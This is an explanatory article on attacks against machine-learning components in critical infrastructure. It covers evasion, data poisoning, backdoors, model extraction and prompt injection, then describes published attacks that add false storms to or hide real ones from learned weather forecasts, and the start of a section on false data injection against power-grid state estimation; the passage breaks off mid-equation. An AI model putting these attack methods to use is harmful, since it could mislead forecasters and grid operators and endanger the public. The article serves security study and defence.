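# Security vulnerabilities of machine-learning components in critical infrastructure and emergency response

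## How a learned component can be attacked

Machine-learning security in critical infrastructure is the study of how an attacker can make a trained model fail inside the systems that deliver electricity, water, weather warnings and emergency help, and of how operators can limit the damage. It draws on the older fields of industrial security, which deals with the computers that run pumps, valves and breakers, and adversarial machine learning, which deals with attacks on models. Many early targets of adversarial machine learning were spam filters and image classifiers, where a mistake usually does little harm, but operators now use related models where a mistake can do much more.

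A learned component is any part of a system whose behaviour comes from data instead of written rules. For example, an engineer can write a rule that sounds a water tank's alarm when the level passes four metres. Or the engineer can train a model on a year of readings from the tank, its pumps and its valves, and have it raise the alarm when new readings depart from the usual pattern. The trained alarm may catch faults that nobody thought to write a rule for. But its output depends on a large set of numerical parameters adjusted during training, so nobody can point to a line of code that determines when it sounds.

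This adds to the attack surface, the set of points at which an attacker can influence the system. An attacker can target the written rule through its code, the computer that runs it and one level sensor. An attacker can target the trained alarm through all of these, and also through the year of readings, any labels, any ready-made model the engineer started from, and every other sensor that feeds it. In other settings, much of the data comes from outside the operator's organization, as with satellite images or calls from the public.

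*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities (what the attacker can change) and knowledge. Together these make up a threat model, and a claim that a model "can be attacked" means very little without one. The attacker may want to cause a particular wrong output, stop a service from answering in time, or make it leak confidential information.

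### Evasion, with numbers

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model, often by a small amount, so that the model gives a wrong output. The attacker must control some of the data that reaches the model in use, but does not need to change the training data or the model.

A toy example shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose an alarm computes a score from 1,000 inputs,

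$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{1000}x_{1000},$$

where every weight $w_i$ is either +1 or −1, and the alarm sounds when $s$ is above 0. A real fault produces a score of 6. The attacker now lowers each input that has weight +1 by 0.01, and raises each input that has weight −1 by 0.01. Every one of these shifts takes 0.01 off the score. There are 1,000 of them, so the score falls by 10, to −4, and the alarm stays silent. If the inputs normally run from 0 to 1, no single input has moved by more than one per cent of its range.

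Random errors of the same size have almost no effect. If each of the 1,000 inputs moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the typical change in the score would be about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or 0.3. Testing on noisy data therefore gives little evidence of security, because a model can tolerate years of sensor noise and still fail the first time an attacker chooses errors that add up.

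To lower the score by the full 10 in the example, the attacker must know the sign of every weight and be able to change every input. An attacker who gets 750 signs right and 250 wrong lowers the score by only 5, and the alarm still sounds. An attacker who can change only 100 inputs lowers it by 1, and would have to shift each of those inputs by 0.1 to lower it by 10. In a plant with sensors on separate networks, the number of inputs an attacker can reach may matter more than any property of the model.

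Many neural networks, though nonlinear, behave roughly linearly close to any input. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each input value, corresponds to the weights of a linear model. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack that needs little computation, shifts every input value by the same small amount in a single step, using the gradient to choose the harmful direction for each.

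Images suit this treatment because pixels can vary almost freely, whereas industrial measurements such as flow, pressure and pump power depend on one another. A change that ignores this dependence may be detectable. Vassilev and colleagues report the same difficulty in network security, where methods borrowed from images produced traffic that could not exist. An attack result on images therefore does not apply to meter readings without further work.

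Knowing the signs of the weights is a form of white-box access, which means knowledge of a model's internal parameters. Vassilev and colleagues also use the term for knowledge of the training data and the model's design. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. An attacker with gray-box access has partial knowledge and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. Researchers run white-box attacks mainly to find the worst case, so the success rate of these attacks is not an estimate of the chance that a real intruder would succeed.

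Keeping the parameters secret still gives only limited protection. An attacker who can submit inputs and see the outputs can estimate the harmful direction by trial, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. With few queries or none, an attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, attack the substitute, and try the result on the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. In the toy example, the substitute only has to get most of the signs right. It is much easier to query a model that a company sells as an online service than one that serves as an alarm on a closed plant network.

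Real attackers may not use any of this mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images.

### Poisoned data, stolen copies and planted text

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. The attacker must control part of the training set, by adding samples or altering existing ones. Controlling the labels makes the attack easier, but "clean-label" attacks don't require it. Some poisoning degrades the model's overall performance, which usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen cases and can leave those figures nearly unchanged.

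Industrial plants can be open to poisoning even when their operators are careful. Equipment wears and its signals drift, so operators often retrain an attack detector on fresh data from the running plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can teach the detector to accept them, and the real attack later passes as normal. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult to mount in practice because it requires some control over the training process. But the real cases they list, including a chatbot and a spam filter, all involved models that kept updating on outside data after release, as a regularly retrained detector does.

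A backdoor is hidden behaviour, usually planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker must normally control some training data to plant the behaviour and a later input to show the trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class they had picked. Ordinary testing tends to miss this because the test images have no patch. An attacker without access to the operator's data can, for example, supply a ready-made model or corrupt the code when the operator outsources the training.

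Model extraction is building a working copy of a model from its observed inputs and outputs. The attacker must be able to send queries and read the replies. The copy will not be exact, but it can perform about as well on the same task, so the attacker can use it to rehearse white-box attacks in private.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which the attacker places text where the model will read it and the model follows that text as an instruction. The attacker can type to the model directly or plant the text in an email, document or web page that the model will later process. Planted text is more troubling for infrastructure because the person using the model may be honest and never see it. The damage also grows with what the model can do. A summariser can mislead its reader, while an agent, a program that lets a model's output trigger actions, may run code or send data to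 outsiders.

### Why these flaws resist patching

Programmers usually fix an ordinary bug by changing the faulty lines, testing the result and releasing the corrected version. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in an early primer for policymakers that flaws in machine learning often cannot be patched this way, and that some attacks need little or no access to the victim's network.

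The toy alarm shows why these attacks are hard to defend against. The attack worked because the score adds up a thousand faint signals, which is also how the alarm detects a faint fault. Halving all the weights doesn't help, because the fault then scores 3, the attack subtracts 5, and the alarm stays silent. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −5 catches this attack, but then every harmless reading that scores between −5 and 0 also sets off the alarm. Defences for large models face the same trade-off. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data, makes a model harder to fool but usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

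Operators can retrain a vulnerable model or put checks around it, but they usually have no way to know whether they have fixed the vulnerability. Cryptographers can prove that certain schemes are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms. Defenders therefore adopt what appears to work, and later attacks often show that it doesn't. One pair of researchers got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another team broke thirteen published defences. Some techniques do give guarantees, but only for some inputs and for changes up to a certain size, or only for networks much smaller than the ones people want to use. Retraining may not remove a backdoor, since backdoors can survive later fine-tuning on clean data.

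Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The name comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the field to the database strictly as data, but a language model has no separate input for data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the usual defences as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not contain it. The NCSC prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that an outsider can trick into acting on their behalf. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the centre also warned that the problem "may never be totally mitigated".

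If the model can't be made safe on its own, most of the protection has to come from the system around it. CSET reached the same conclusion and pointed to redundant components and human oversight.

### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

The effect of fooling a model depends on what the model is connected to. Operational technology (OT) means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, a set of levels that runs from the equipment at the bottom to the business offices at the top. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published in December 2025.

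| Purdue level | What sits there | Use of learned components |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: Local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Lightweight trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a safe state |
| 2: Local supervision | Control-room displays and supervisory systems for one process | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
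| 3: Site-wide supervision | Site management systems and historians, which store past readings | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents for workflow; joint analysis of OT and IT data for threats |

CISA and its partners include potential uses along with established ones, so the table is not a record of actual deployments. Predictive models that work on measurements belong mostly to levels 0 to 3, where evasion and poisoning are the obvious concerns. Language models belong mostly to levels 4 and 5, where prompt injection is a concern as well.

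An attack at one level can also affect others. A false reading from a sensor at level 0 can fool a model at level 2, then be stored in the historian at level 3 and end up in the data for the next round of training. One compromised sensor may therefore be used first for evasion and later for poisoning. New connections add further risk, and the agencies single out remotely accessible, internet-exposed paths. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. Weather services, emergency call centres and armed forces do not fit neatly into the Purdue model, but one can still ask who supplies the data and what actions the output triggers.

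### Attacks on AI, attacks made with AI, and failures with no attacker

AI poses three kinds of risk to infrastructure, which people often confuse. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, CISA distinguished them in an analysis of risk assessments from January 2024, and the US Department of Homeland Security used the distinction in its guidelines for operators.

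Attacks on AI target a learned component, as when someone alters meter readings to fool a model. Attacks made with AI use a model as a tool, as when a criminal has a language model write a convincing email to a grid operator. The victim of such an attack may own no learned component. IBM's *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* gives this kind of social engineering as a typical case. Failures with no attacker come from faults in design or use. A common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives. For example, a plant changes its production process and the old model starts raising false alarms.

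These categories can overlap, since an attacker can use AI to attack AI, and an operator who sees a wrong output may not know at first whether someone caused it. But evidence of one kind of problem is not evidence of another. A forecast model's failure to predict a storm does not show that the model is open to attack, and a wave of machine-written phishing does not show whether a water plant's anomaly detector can be fooled. Ordinary intrusion, such as breaking into the server that runs a model, is a further category, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to conventional cybersecurity. The cases that follow mostly concern attacks on AI.

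## Weather forecasts: inventing and hiding storms

Weather services depend on many instruments they do not own. Readings come from land stations, buoys, balloons, aircraft and ships, but satellites supply nearly 90% of the data used in a global forecast. US agencies operate 49 of the contributing satellites, European agencies 14 and Chinese agencies 3. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, studied how someone who controlled just one satellite could alter a machine-learning model's forecast. Using past weather data, they found that very small changes to the model's starting point could add hurricane-strength wind to a forecast or remove a real cyclone from it.

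### From observations to a forecast

A forecast model needs a value for every weather variable at every point of a regular grid, but instruments report from scattered places. Data assimilation fills the gap. It starts from a short forecast made a few hours earlier, called the background, and corrects it with the new observations, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate. For a single temperature, the correction is

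$$x_a = x_b + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_o^2}\,(y - x_b),$$

where $x_b$ is the background, $y$ is the observation, $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_o$ are their typical errors, and $x_a$ is the result, which meteorologists call the analysis. If the background is 10 °C, a thermometer reads 12 °C, and each is typically off by 1 °C, the analysis is 11 °C. An attacker who pushes the thermometer up to 13 °C raises the analysis by only half a degree. Where many honest instruments cover the same spot, the false reading counts for even less.

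Real systems correct millions of values together, and one observation can change variables that the instrument did not measure. Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, found that a single temperature observation over the North Pacific would also change the winds around it. Assimilation takes a lot of computing, about 40% of the total at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), according to Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) in *HealDA*.

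A traditional model then uses the equations of physics to calculate the next state of the atmosphere. A learned model replaces only this calculation. GenCast, Google's model and the target of the 2025 attack, takes the current analysis and the one from 12 hours before, and produces the state 12 hours ahead. It then uses that output as the new current state and repeats the step, so a two-day forecast takes four steps. Gupta and colleagues note that almost all learned models still start from an analysis made by a conventional assimilation system. A false observation therefore reaches learned and physics-based models in the same way, through the analysis.

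### Learned models in daily use

ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, operationally on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). On 1 July 2025 it added an ensemble version, which makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather and runs alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026 and at the same time stopped running experimental learned models from other developers, such as Aurora and FourCastNet (ECMWF, 2026).

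The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched three learned systems on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). One makes a single forecast, another makes an ensemble, and NOAA describes the third as combining learned and physics-based forecasts. An upgrade to the single-forecast model took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026).

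It is less clear whether public warnings depend on these models. NOAA presents its models as guidance for forecasters, which suggests that a person with access to other forecasts still decides whether to issue a warning. ECMWF supplies forecasts to national services, which issue the warnings. To affect a warning, a false forecast from a machine-learning model would therefore have to convince a forecaster. This may be easier than it sounds, because NOAA promotes its new model partly for predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones better at longer range. A forecaster who sees it disagree with the physics-based model has a good reason to believe it. Other users, such as wind and solar farm operators, can also act on a forecast without waiting for a warning.

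GenCast is a diffusion model (explained below), unlike ECMWF's operational AIFS ensemble. ECMWF says its ensemble needs only one run of the network per forecast step, while a diffusion model needs many. The numbers that follow therefore measure GenCast's weakness, not AIFS's.

### One satellite against GenCast

The attacker in this study wants to change the forecast for a chosen place and time. They might sabotage a satellite from inside the agency that runs it, tamper with its transmissions or break into a ground station. They might also be the satellite's operator, acting on behalf of a government. A polar-orbiting satellite passes over each grid point about twice a day, so its data can influence the analysis all over the world. The attacker also has white-box access to GenCast, because Google has published its parameters.

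One satellite among many can't change the analysis much. Imgrund and colleagues therefore required the changes to each variable to average zero and to have a standard deviation no greater than a cap $\epsilon$. The attacker's problem is then

$$\min_{\delta^{t},\,\delta^{t-1}} \; \mathcal{A}\big(f(X^{t}+\delta^{t},\; X^{t-1}+\delta^{t-1})\big) \quad \text{with } \mu_v = 0 \text{ and } \sigma_v \le \epsilon \text{ for every variable } v.$$

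Here $X^t$ and $X^{t-1}$ are the two analyses that GenCast starts from, $\delta^t$ and $\delta^{t-1}$ are the attacker's changes, $f$ runs the forecast up to the target time, and $\mathcal{A}$ measures how far the result is from what the attacker wants. To create a storm over London, for example, the attacker can set $\mathcal{A}$ to minus the lowest wind speed forecast in the London area. Minimizing this raises the forecast wind across the whole area. The search follows the gradient, as in the evasion attacks described earlier. After each step, it subtracts the average change from each variable and shrinks any change that exceeds the cap.

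A diffusion model makes this search difficult. GenCast produces each 12-hour step by starting from random noise and gradually removing it in 40 passes through a network that also receives the two previous states. A two-day forecast needs four such steps, or 160 passes, and computing a gradient through all of them takes too much computing power. The randomness also makes the search harder, because a change that produces a storm from one draw of noise may do very little from another.

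Earlier attacks on diffusion models computed the gradient through a single pass at one randomly chosen noise level. At a low noise level the forecast is nearly finished, so changing the input barely affects it, while at a high level the effect is larger and the task harder. The search jumps between these cases and doesn't settle on a reliable change. Imgrund and colleagues instead drew one level from the noisier half of the range and one from the cleaner half, and ran the network through both in order. This cut the 160 passes to eight. They repeated the search for 50 rounds with fresh noise, which favours changes that work regardless of the draw. When they switched back to a single pass and kept everything else the same, the attack lost about 41% of its effect on wind, 28% on temperature and 66% on rain.

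### What the attack achieved

For the main experiment, they drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, including Leipzig, Suez and Los Angeles, and gave each a random target time in 2022. They changed the analysis from two days before the target time and took the median of five GenCast forecasts. Each state had more than five million values on a grid of 65,160 points spaced one degree apart.

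To set the cap, they reasoned that about 100 satellites feed ECMWF's assimilation, so an average satellite accounts for about 1% of the total observation error. They limited the attacker's added noise to less than that, at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error.

An attack counted as a success when the forecast departed from the seasonal norm by more than a threshold for extreme weather. On average, wind and temperature crossed their thresholds at a noise level of about 0.08%, and rain at less than 0.05%. At the maximum noise level of 0.25%, the attack added an average of 30.7 m/s to wind speed over 12 hours, 24.6 °C to temperature and 221 mm to rainfall over 12 hours. The added wind, about 111 km/h, is close to the peak winds of a weak hurricane. Two older attacks on diffusion models never reached the wind or rain threshold within that noise limit. Places farther from the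 equator required somewhat more noise, but the attack could still succeed at all of them.

These maximum figures show how far a maliciously chosen input can push the forecast, but changes that large would make poor attacks because a forecaster who saw tomorrow's temperature jump by 24.6 °C would suspect a fault. The small amount of noise needed to cross the threshold is more worrying, since the resulting forecast could show believable bad weather. The thresholds are global averages, so crossing one means something different in a calm inland city than on a stormy coast.

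In the paper's experiments, the attack can change values across the whole grid, and the cap limits the size of the changes. The abstract, however, says that the attack changes less than "0.1 % of the measurements", which suggests that an attacker rewrites only about 5,000 of the five million values. The 0.1% appears to be the 0.08% noise level, rounded up and described as a share of the measurements.

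The 0.25% is ambiguous too, because it could limit either the attacker's own changes or the rise in total noise. If it limits the rise in total noise, the attacker's changes can be about 7% of the background error. This is because independent errors combine through their squares, so adding an error of size 0.07 to an existing error of size 1 gives a total of $\sqrt{1 + 0.07^2}$, or about 1.0025. The original study probably applied the cap this way. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, reran the attack with a budget of 0.07 in normalised units, which they say follows the original code. With a background error of 1 °C, the typical change would be 0.07 °C instead of 0.0025 °C. Both are small compared with ordinary errors, but the larger change would be considerably harder to produce through a single satellite.

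Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. In the previous section's toy alarm, 1,000 well-chosen errors had about 30 times the effect of random ones. This advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so in an equally simple model with five million inputs, well-chosen errors would have more than 2,000 times the effect. GenCast isn't that simple, and weather on the far side of the world has little effect on London within two days, but the same principle applies.

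The team then tried to hide three real events, changing the analysis two and a half days before each one's peak:

- Cyclone Amphan struck India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka in May 2020. GenCast had predicted the heavy rain correctly, and the attack removed it from the target region. In the false forecast, the storm dropped its rain over the sea and weakened before landfall, which is a thing that storms do.
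- The attack also erased the European heat wave of 2006, including parts outside the target region. But it overshot, giving 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. The authors suggest that an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one.
- For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they lowered the forecast wind at the real landfall near New Orleans and raised it at another point. The predicted track moved to the new point, and so did the centre of low pressure, although the attack had targeted only the wind.

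Three hand-picked events can't establish a success rate. The Amphan case is the most troubling of the three because every stage of the false forecast looks like ordinary weather, so readers would have no obvious reason to question it.

### Better disguises and other ways in

Other groups have attacked different models and put more effort into disguising the attack. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet, an Nvidia model that is not a diffusion model, again with white-box access. They first allowed any change to the input and made a 24-hour forecast resemble the weather 120 hours ahead. A meteorologist would notice changes this crude, so they developed WAAPO, a method that restricts them. The attacker may change only chosen variables, such as surface temperature, and only inside a chosen region, such as South America. The search also penalises extreme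 values and abrupt jumps between neighbouring points. Without the penalty on jumps, the altered area was visible as a patch on the map.

Arif and colleagues contrast this with random noise, which hardly changed FourCastNet's forecasts in an earlier test. But that test compared the average of many noisy forecasts with the original forecast, and averaging cancels much of the scatter. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) supports the contrast better, noting that small random changes to the input are known to produce too little spread in learned ensembles.

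In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) defined disguise more exactly. A false input should stay close to the original, change the forecast only at the target, and keep the usual resemblance between neighbouring places and successive days. They tried three existing attacks on a model of daily rain and temperature at 1,320 points across North America. The attacks did not easily meet all these conditions at once. One that produced a false forecast of heavy rain in Iowa, for instance, visibly changed the input far from Iowa.

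Their own method, FABLE, splits the data into coarse and fine patterns before changing it. For example, one can store two neighbouring readings of 10 and 12 as a sum and a difference. Changing only the difference raises one reading and lowers the other by the same amount, so the local average stays the same. FABLE puts its larger changes into these fine differences. The authors report that it reaches the target about as well as existing methods and leaves the input looking more natural.

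WAAPO hides a change by confining and smoothing it, while FABLE hides it in fine detail. Like the GenCast attack, both alter gridded data. FABLE's changes may be harder to produce through real instruments than WAAPO's, because assimilation tends to smooth out detail that neighbouring observations don't support.

An attacker could also alter the finished forecast instead of the weather model's input. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025), by some of the same researchers as FABLE, describes Cyc-Attack, a method that changes the forecast before another program reads a cyclone's track from it. Cyc-Attack uses a learned imitation of the tracking program to find the changes, and tries to avoid zigzag tracks that would reveal the tampering. The attacker needs access to the forecast files rather than to a satellite. An attacker could also interfere with a model's training.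 Deng and colleagues cite an experiment in which several participants jointly trained a temperature model, and corrupting a few of the participants distorted predictions over large regions.

### Would anyone notice?

Weather services already check incoming data, mainly by comparing each reading with its neighbours, earlier readings and the best current estimate. They designed these checks to catch broken instruments, and a change smaller than the usual error passes.

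Imgrund and colleagues therefore tried a stronger test. An attack adds noise, so the total variance of the data should rise, and a chi-square test can show whether the rise is larger than chance would explain. They assumed that the defender knows the natural error exactly, which no real service does, and that this error never changes. Even so, the test detected only 3.07% of the wind attacks, 2.96% of the temperature attacks and 0.20% of the rain attacks, each set at the lowest noise that produced an extreme forecast. The two older attack methods needed more noise to produce the same result, so the test detected them more than 95% of the time, except for one method on temperature, which it detected 46% of the time.

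The authors conclude from this that statistical detection is not a viable defence. That goes further than their experiment, which tested only variance, a measure of how much noise there is but not where it is. Ueyama and colleagues found that the attack leaves a distinctive pattern. They adapted the attack to 219 cases of extreme rain in 2022, changing only temperature and wind in one of GenCast's two input states, and it removed 95% of the rain in the target areas. But the largest changes were high in the atmosphere, whereas heavy rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. In some cases the rain vanished with no increase nearby, and GenCast's internal values moved away from those that real weather produces. A forecasting service could look for signs like these.

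An attacker could also learn to avoid them. Ueyama and colleagues study weather control and look for small physical interventions that would reduce dangerous rain, but their method could also be used to make realistic forgeries. It steers GenCast's noise removal toward a drier forecast instead of adding changes directly to the state, so the result stays closer to weather that is likely under GenCast. At one setting it removed 80% of the rain and, like the attack, brought every target point below the extreme threshold, with about a fifth of the attack's error elsewhere in the world. The changes were also smaller and lower in the atmosphere.

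### From a laboratory attack to a real one

Access to the model is the smallest obstacle for a real attacker. Imgrund and colleagues list GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS among the publicly released models. If a service kept its model private, an attack would be much harder. A system that makes one forecast every 12 hours would take about 500 days to answer 1,000 black-box queries. Building a copy from published forecasts would also be slow, because the attacker can't choose the inputs.

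The gap between raw readings and the grid is more serious, because all three input attacks above edit gridded data directly, while a satellite operator controls only the satellite's readings, which assimilation then blends with other data. To change the wind at a given height, the attacker may have to falsify radiation measurements and rely on assimilation to turn them into the intended wind. The cap on noise limits the size of the change, but false readings from one satellite may still be unable to produce the required pattern.

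Imgrund and colleagues respond that their cap is conservative and that learned assimilation may soon remove the obstacle. HealDA, a learned assimilation system built by Gupta and colleagues, turns about ten million observations from a 24-hour window into a global analysis in under a second on one graphics chip. Forecasts that start from its analysis trail those that start from ERA5, the standard record of past weather, by less than a day in skill. With a learned network at every stage, an attacker could in principle compute gradients back to individual readings. Those gradients would show whether one satellite is enough for an attack, and defenders could use them to test this first.

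A real attacker must also send the false readings before the analysis is finished, and so would have to guess the analysis from which the attack computes its changes. Ueyama and colleagues point out that the original attack does not account for such delays. Weather services also issue new forecasts several times a day, so the attacker must keep the deception going. Few people will cancel an evacuation if Amphan disappears from one forecast and returns in the next. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that sustaining the attack could help, because each analysis carries traces of earlier ones and the changes could build up slowly. But today those traces usually pass through a physics-based model, which may not preserve a change designed for GenCast.

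Ground stations are much easier to control than satellites, and some owners have a reason to cheat. WeatherXM, for example, pays the owners of thousands of private weather stations in more than 80 countries. In *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing*, Ballandies, Chiu and Tessone (2026) studied a scheme that would pay each station according to how strongly its data influences a learned forecast, as measured by the gradient. They simulated 3,700 cases of cheating. In most of them, one, three or five stations exaggerated how unusual their readings were. In others, stations sent the long-term average for their location, which requires no working instrument.

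For one of the two models, comparing a station's score with its own past scores always placed a cheat among the five most suspicious stations. Methods without an earlier record failed completely, and the stations that sent long-term averages escaped detection. These cheats wanted money, and the study does not cover readings designed to mislead the model. But an attacker could use the same gradient that shows which stations deserve the most pay to find the ones most worth attacking. In the six-hour forecasts, a station's influence fell sharply with distance, so an attacker interested in one city would start with the stations around it.

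### Are physics-based models any safer?

None of these studies tests its attack on a physics-based model, so they don't show that learned models are more fragile. The atmosphere is chaotic, so every good model of it must amplify small differences. Gupta and colleagues estimate that forecast error roughly doubles each day. At that rate, an error of 0.1 °C grows to 0.4 °C in two days, far less than the changes in the GenCast experiments. However, that rate describes ordinary errors, and a deliberately chosen change can grow much faster.

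Meteorologists have looked for such changes for decades. They use an adjoint, which computes how a physics-based model's forecast depends on each part of its starting state, much as a gradient does for a neural network. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes this as an established technique for tracing forecast errors and finding the regions that matter most, and gives the growth of tropical cyclones as one use. In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman suggested that small, well-chosen changes might steer real weather, and others have since explored the idea in physics-based simulations.

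Learned models seem to share some of the atmosphere's sensitivity. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) presents a method for finding the changes that grow fastest by running a forecast repeatedly from slightly altered states. The method works on both learned and physics-based models. Applied to Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, it turned random noise into growing patterns that made meteorological sense. Toedtli and colleagues used GraphCast, another learned model, to estimate forecast uncertainty inside an assimilation system for a month. It did at least as well as a physics-based model at most heights.

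But learned models also respond in ways that the atmosphere does not. Toedtli and colleagues describe the evidence on gradients as mixed, with one study finding unphysical features and another finding good agreement with an adjoint. Several of the unphysical responses occur at the top of the modelled atmosphere. Toedtli and colleagues' results deteriorated there, possibly in part because of false sensitivities that others had reported. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) repeatedly overwrote GraphCast's temperatures with correct ones, and the model became unstable until they stopped overwriting the highest levels. The adapted GenCast attack also made its largest changes at upper levels. The models and tests differ, so the resemblance may be a coincidence, but the upper levels would be a sensible place to look for a weakness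 peculiar to learned models.

Diggikar and colleagues also found large differences between models. When they inserted correct data for one variable, the measured effect on the others ranged from 20.5% in GraphCast to 52.2% in Prithvi WxC. Ueyama and colleagues also saw differences when they applied changes designed for GenCast to GraphCast. The changes reduced the forecast rain in cases from India and Brazil, but not enough in one from Japan. An attack designed for one learned model may therefore work on another, but neither success nor failure is assured.

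The decisive experiment would be to start a physics-based model from an analysis that fools GenCast and see whether the false storm appears there too. Ueyama and colleagues propose something like this for their own interventions, but note that a physics-based model needs a starting state in which wind, temperature and pressure balance, and an unbalanced change may die away quickly. If most attacks died away, comparing the two kinds of forecast would expose them. If the false storm appeared in both, the comparison would not reveal the attack, and learned models would mainly make the attack quicker to compute. Ueyama and colleagues needed about 14 seconds per event to compute their interventions.

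Imgrund and colleagues doubt that comparing learned and physics-based forecasts is enough. If a service consults the physics-based model only when the learned one predicts extreme weather, it will miss every storm that an attacker has hidden. And a disagreement between the models doesn't prove an attack, because learned models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately. The first objection is weaker where both kinds of model run all the time, as at ECMWF, because forecasters can then look for storms missing from either one. The second is harder to answer, because as learned models improve, forecasters will more often be right to side with them, and so will be more likely to do so when someone has tampered with the data.

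The other defences they consider have drawbacks. Adversarial training would probably take too much computation for models of this size, or would make them less accurate. Using only trusted data sources would leave out useful observations, and an attacker might still compromise a trusted one. They advised delaying large-scale use of learned forecasts unless services could fully trust their data. ECMWF and NOAA have gone ahead with learned forecasts, but still run physics-based ones beside them.

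## Power grids: false measurements that pass the checks

Software in a grid's control room estimates the grid's current state from many imperfect readings. Electrical readings depend strictly on one another, so engineers developed a test of whether they agree, in order to catch faulty meters. In 2009, three computer scientists showed how an attacker could pass this test with false readings. Other researchers have since proposed trained models that catch such attacks, and more recently researchers have shown how to fool those models too.

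### The residual test

Meters at substations measure the power flowing along each line and the power entering or leaving the grid at each bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Operators also need the voltage at every bus, including its phase angle, which is the timing of the alternating voltage relative to a reference bus. Power flows along a line largely because the phase angles at its two ends differ. State estimation computes the most likely voltages from the meter readings. Other software uses these estimates to calculate how much each generator should produce and to check whether the grid could withstand the loss of a line.

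In the simplest version, engineers ignore differences in the size of the voltages and treat the relation between readings and angles as linear:

$$z = Hx + e.$$

Here $z$ holds the $m$ readings, $x$ the $n$ unknown angles and $e$ the meter errors. The matrix $H$ depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. There are more readings than unknowns, so normally no choice of $x$ fits them all exactly. The software computes the estimate $\hat{x}$ that minimizes the sum of the squared misfits, giving more weight to the more precise meters. It reports bad data if the size of the remaining misfit, called the residual, $\lVert z - H\hat{x}\rVert$, exceeds a threshold.

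Suppose two equally good meters measure the same quantity and read 10.1 and 9.9. The estimate is their average, 10. Each reading is 0.1 away from it, so the residual is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2}$, or 0.14. If each meter is typically off by 0.1, a threshold of about 0.2 gives a false alarm on 5% of untampered readings, and these two pass. If an attacker adds 3 to the first meter's reading, the estimate moves to 11.5, but the residual rises to 2.26 and triggers the alarm. Adding 3 to both readings moves the estimate to 13 and leaves the residual at 0.14, so the false readings pass.

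Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works on a grid of any size. The attacker picks the error $c$ that they want in the estimate and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The estimate becomes $\hat{x} + c$, and the misfit is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x},$$

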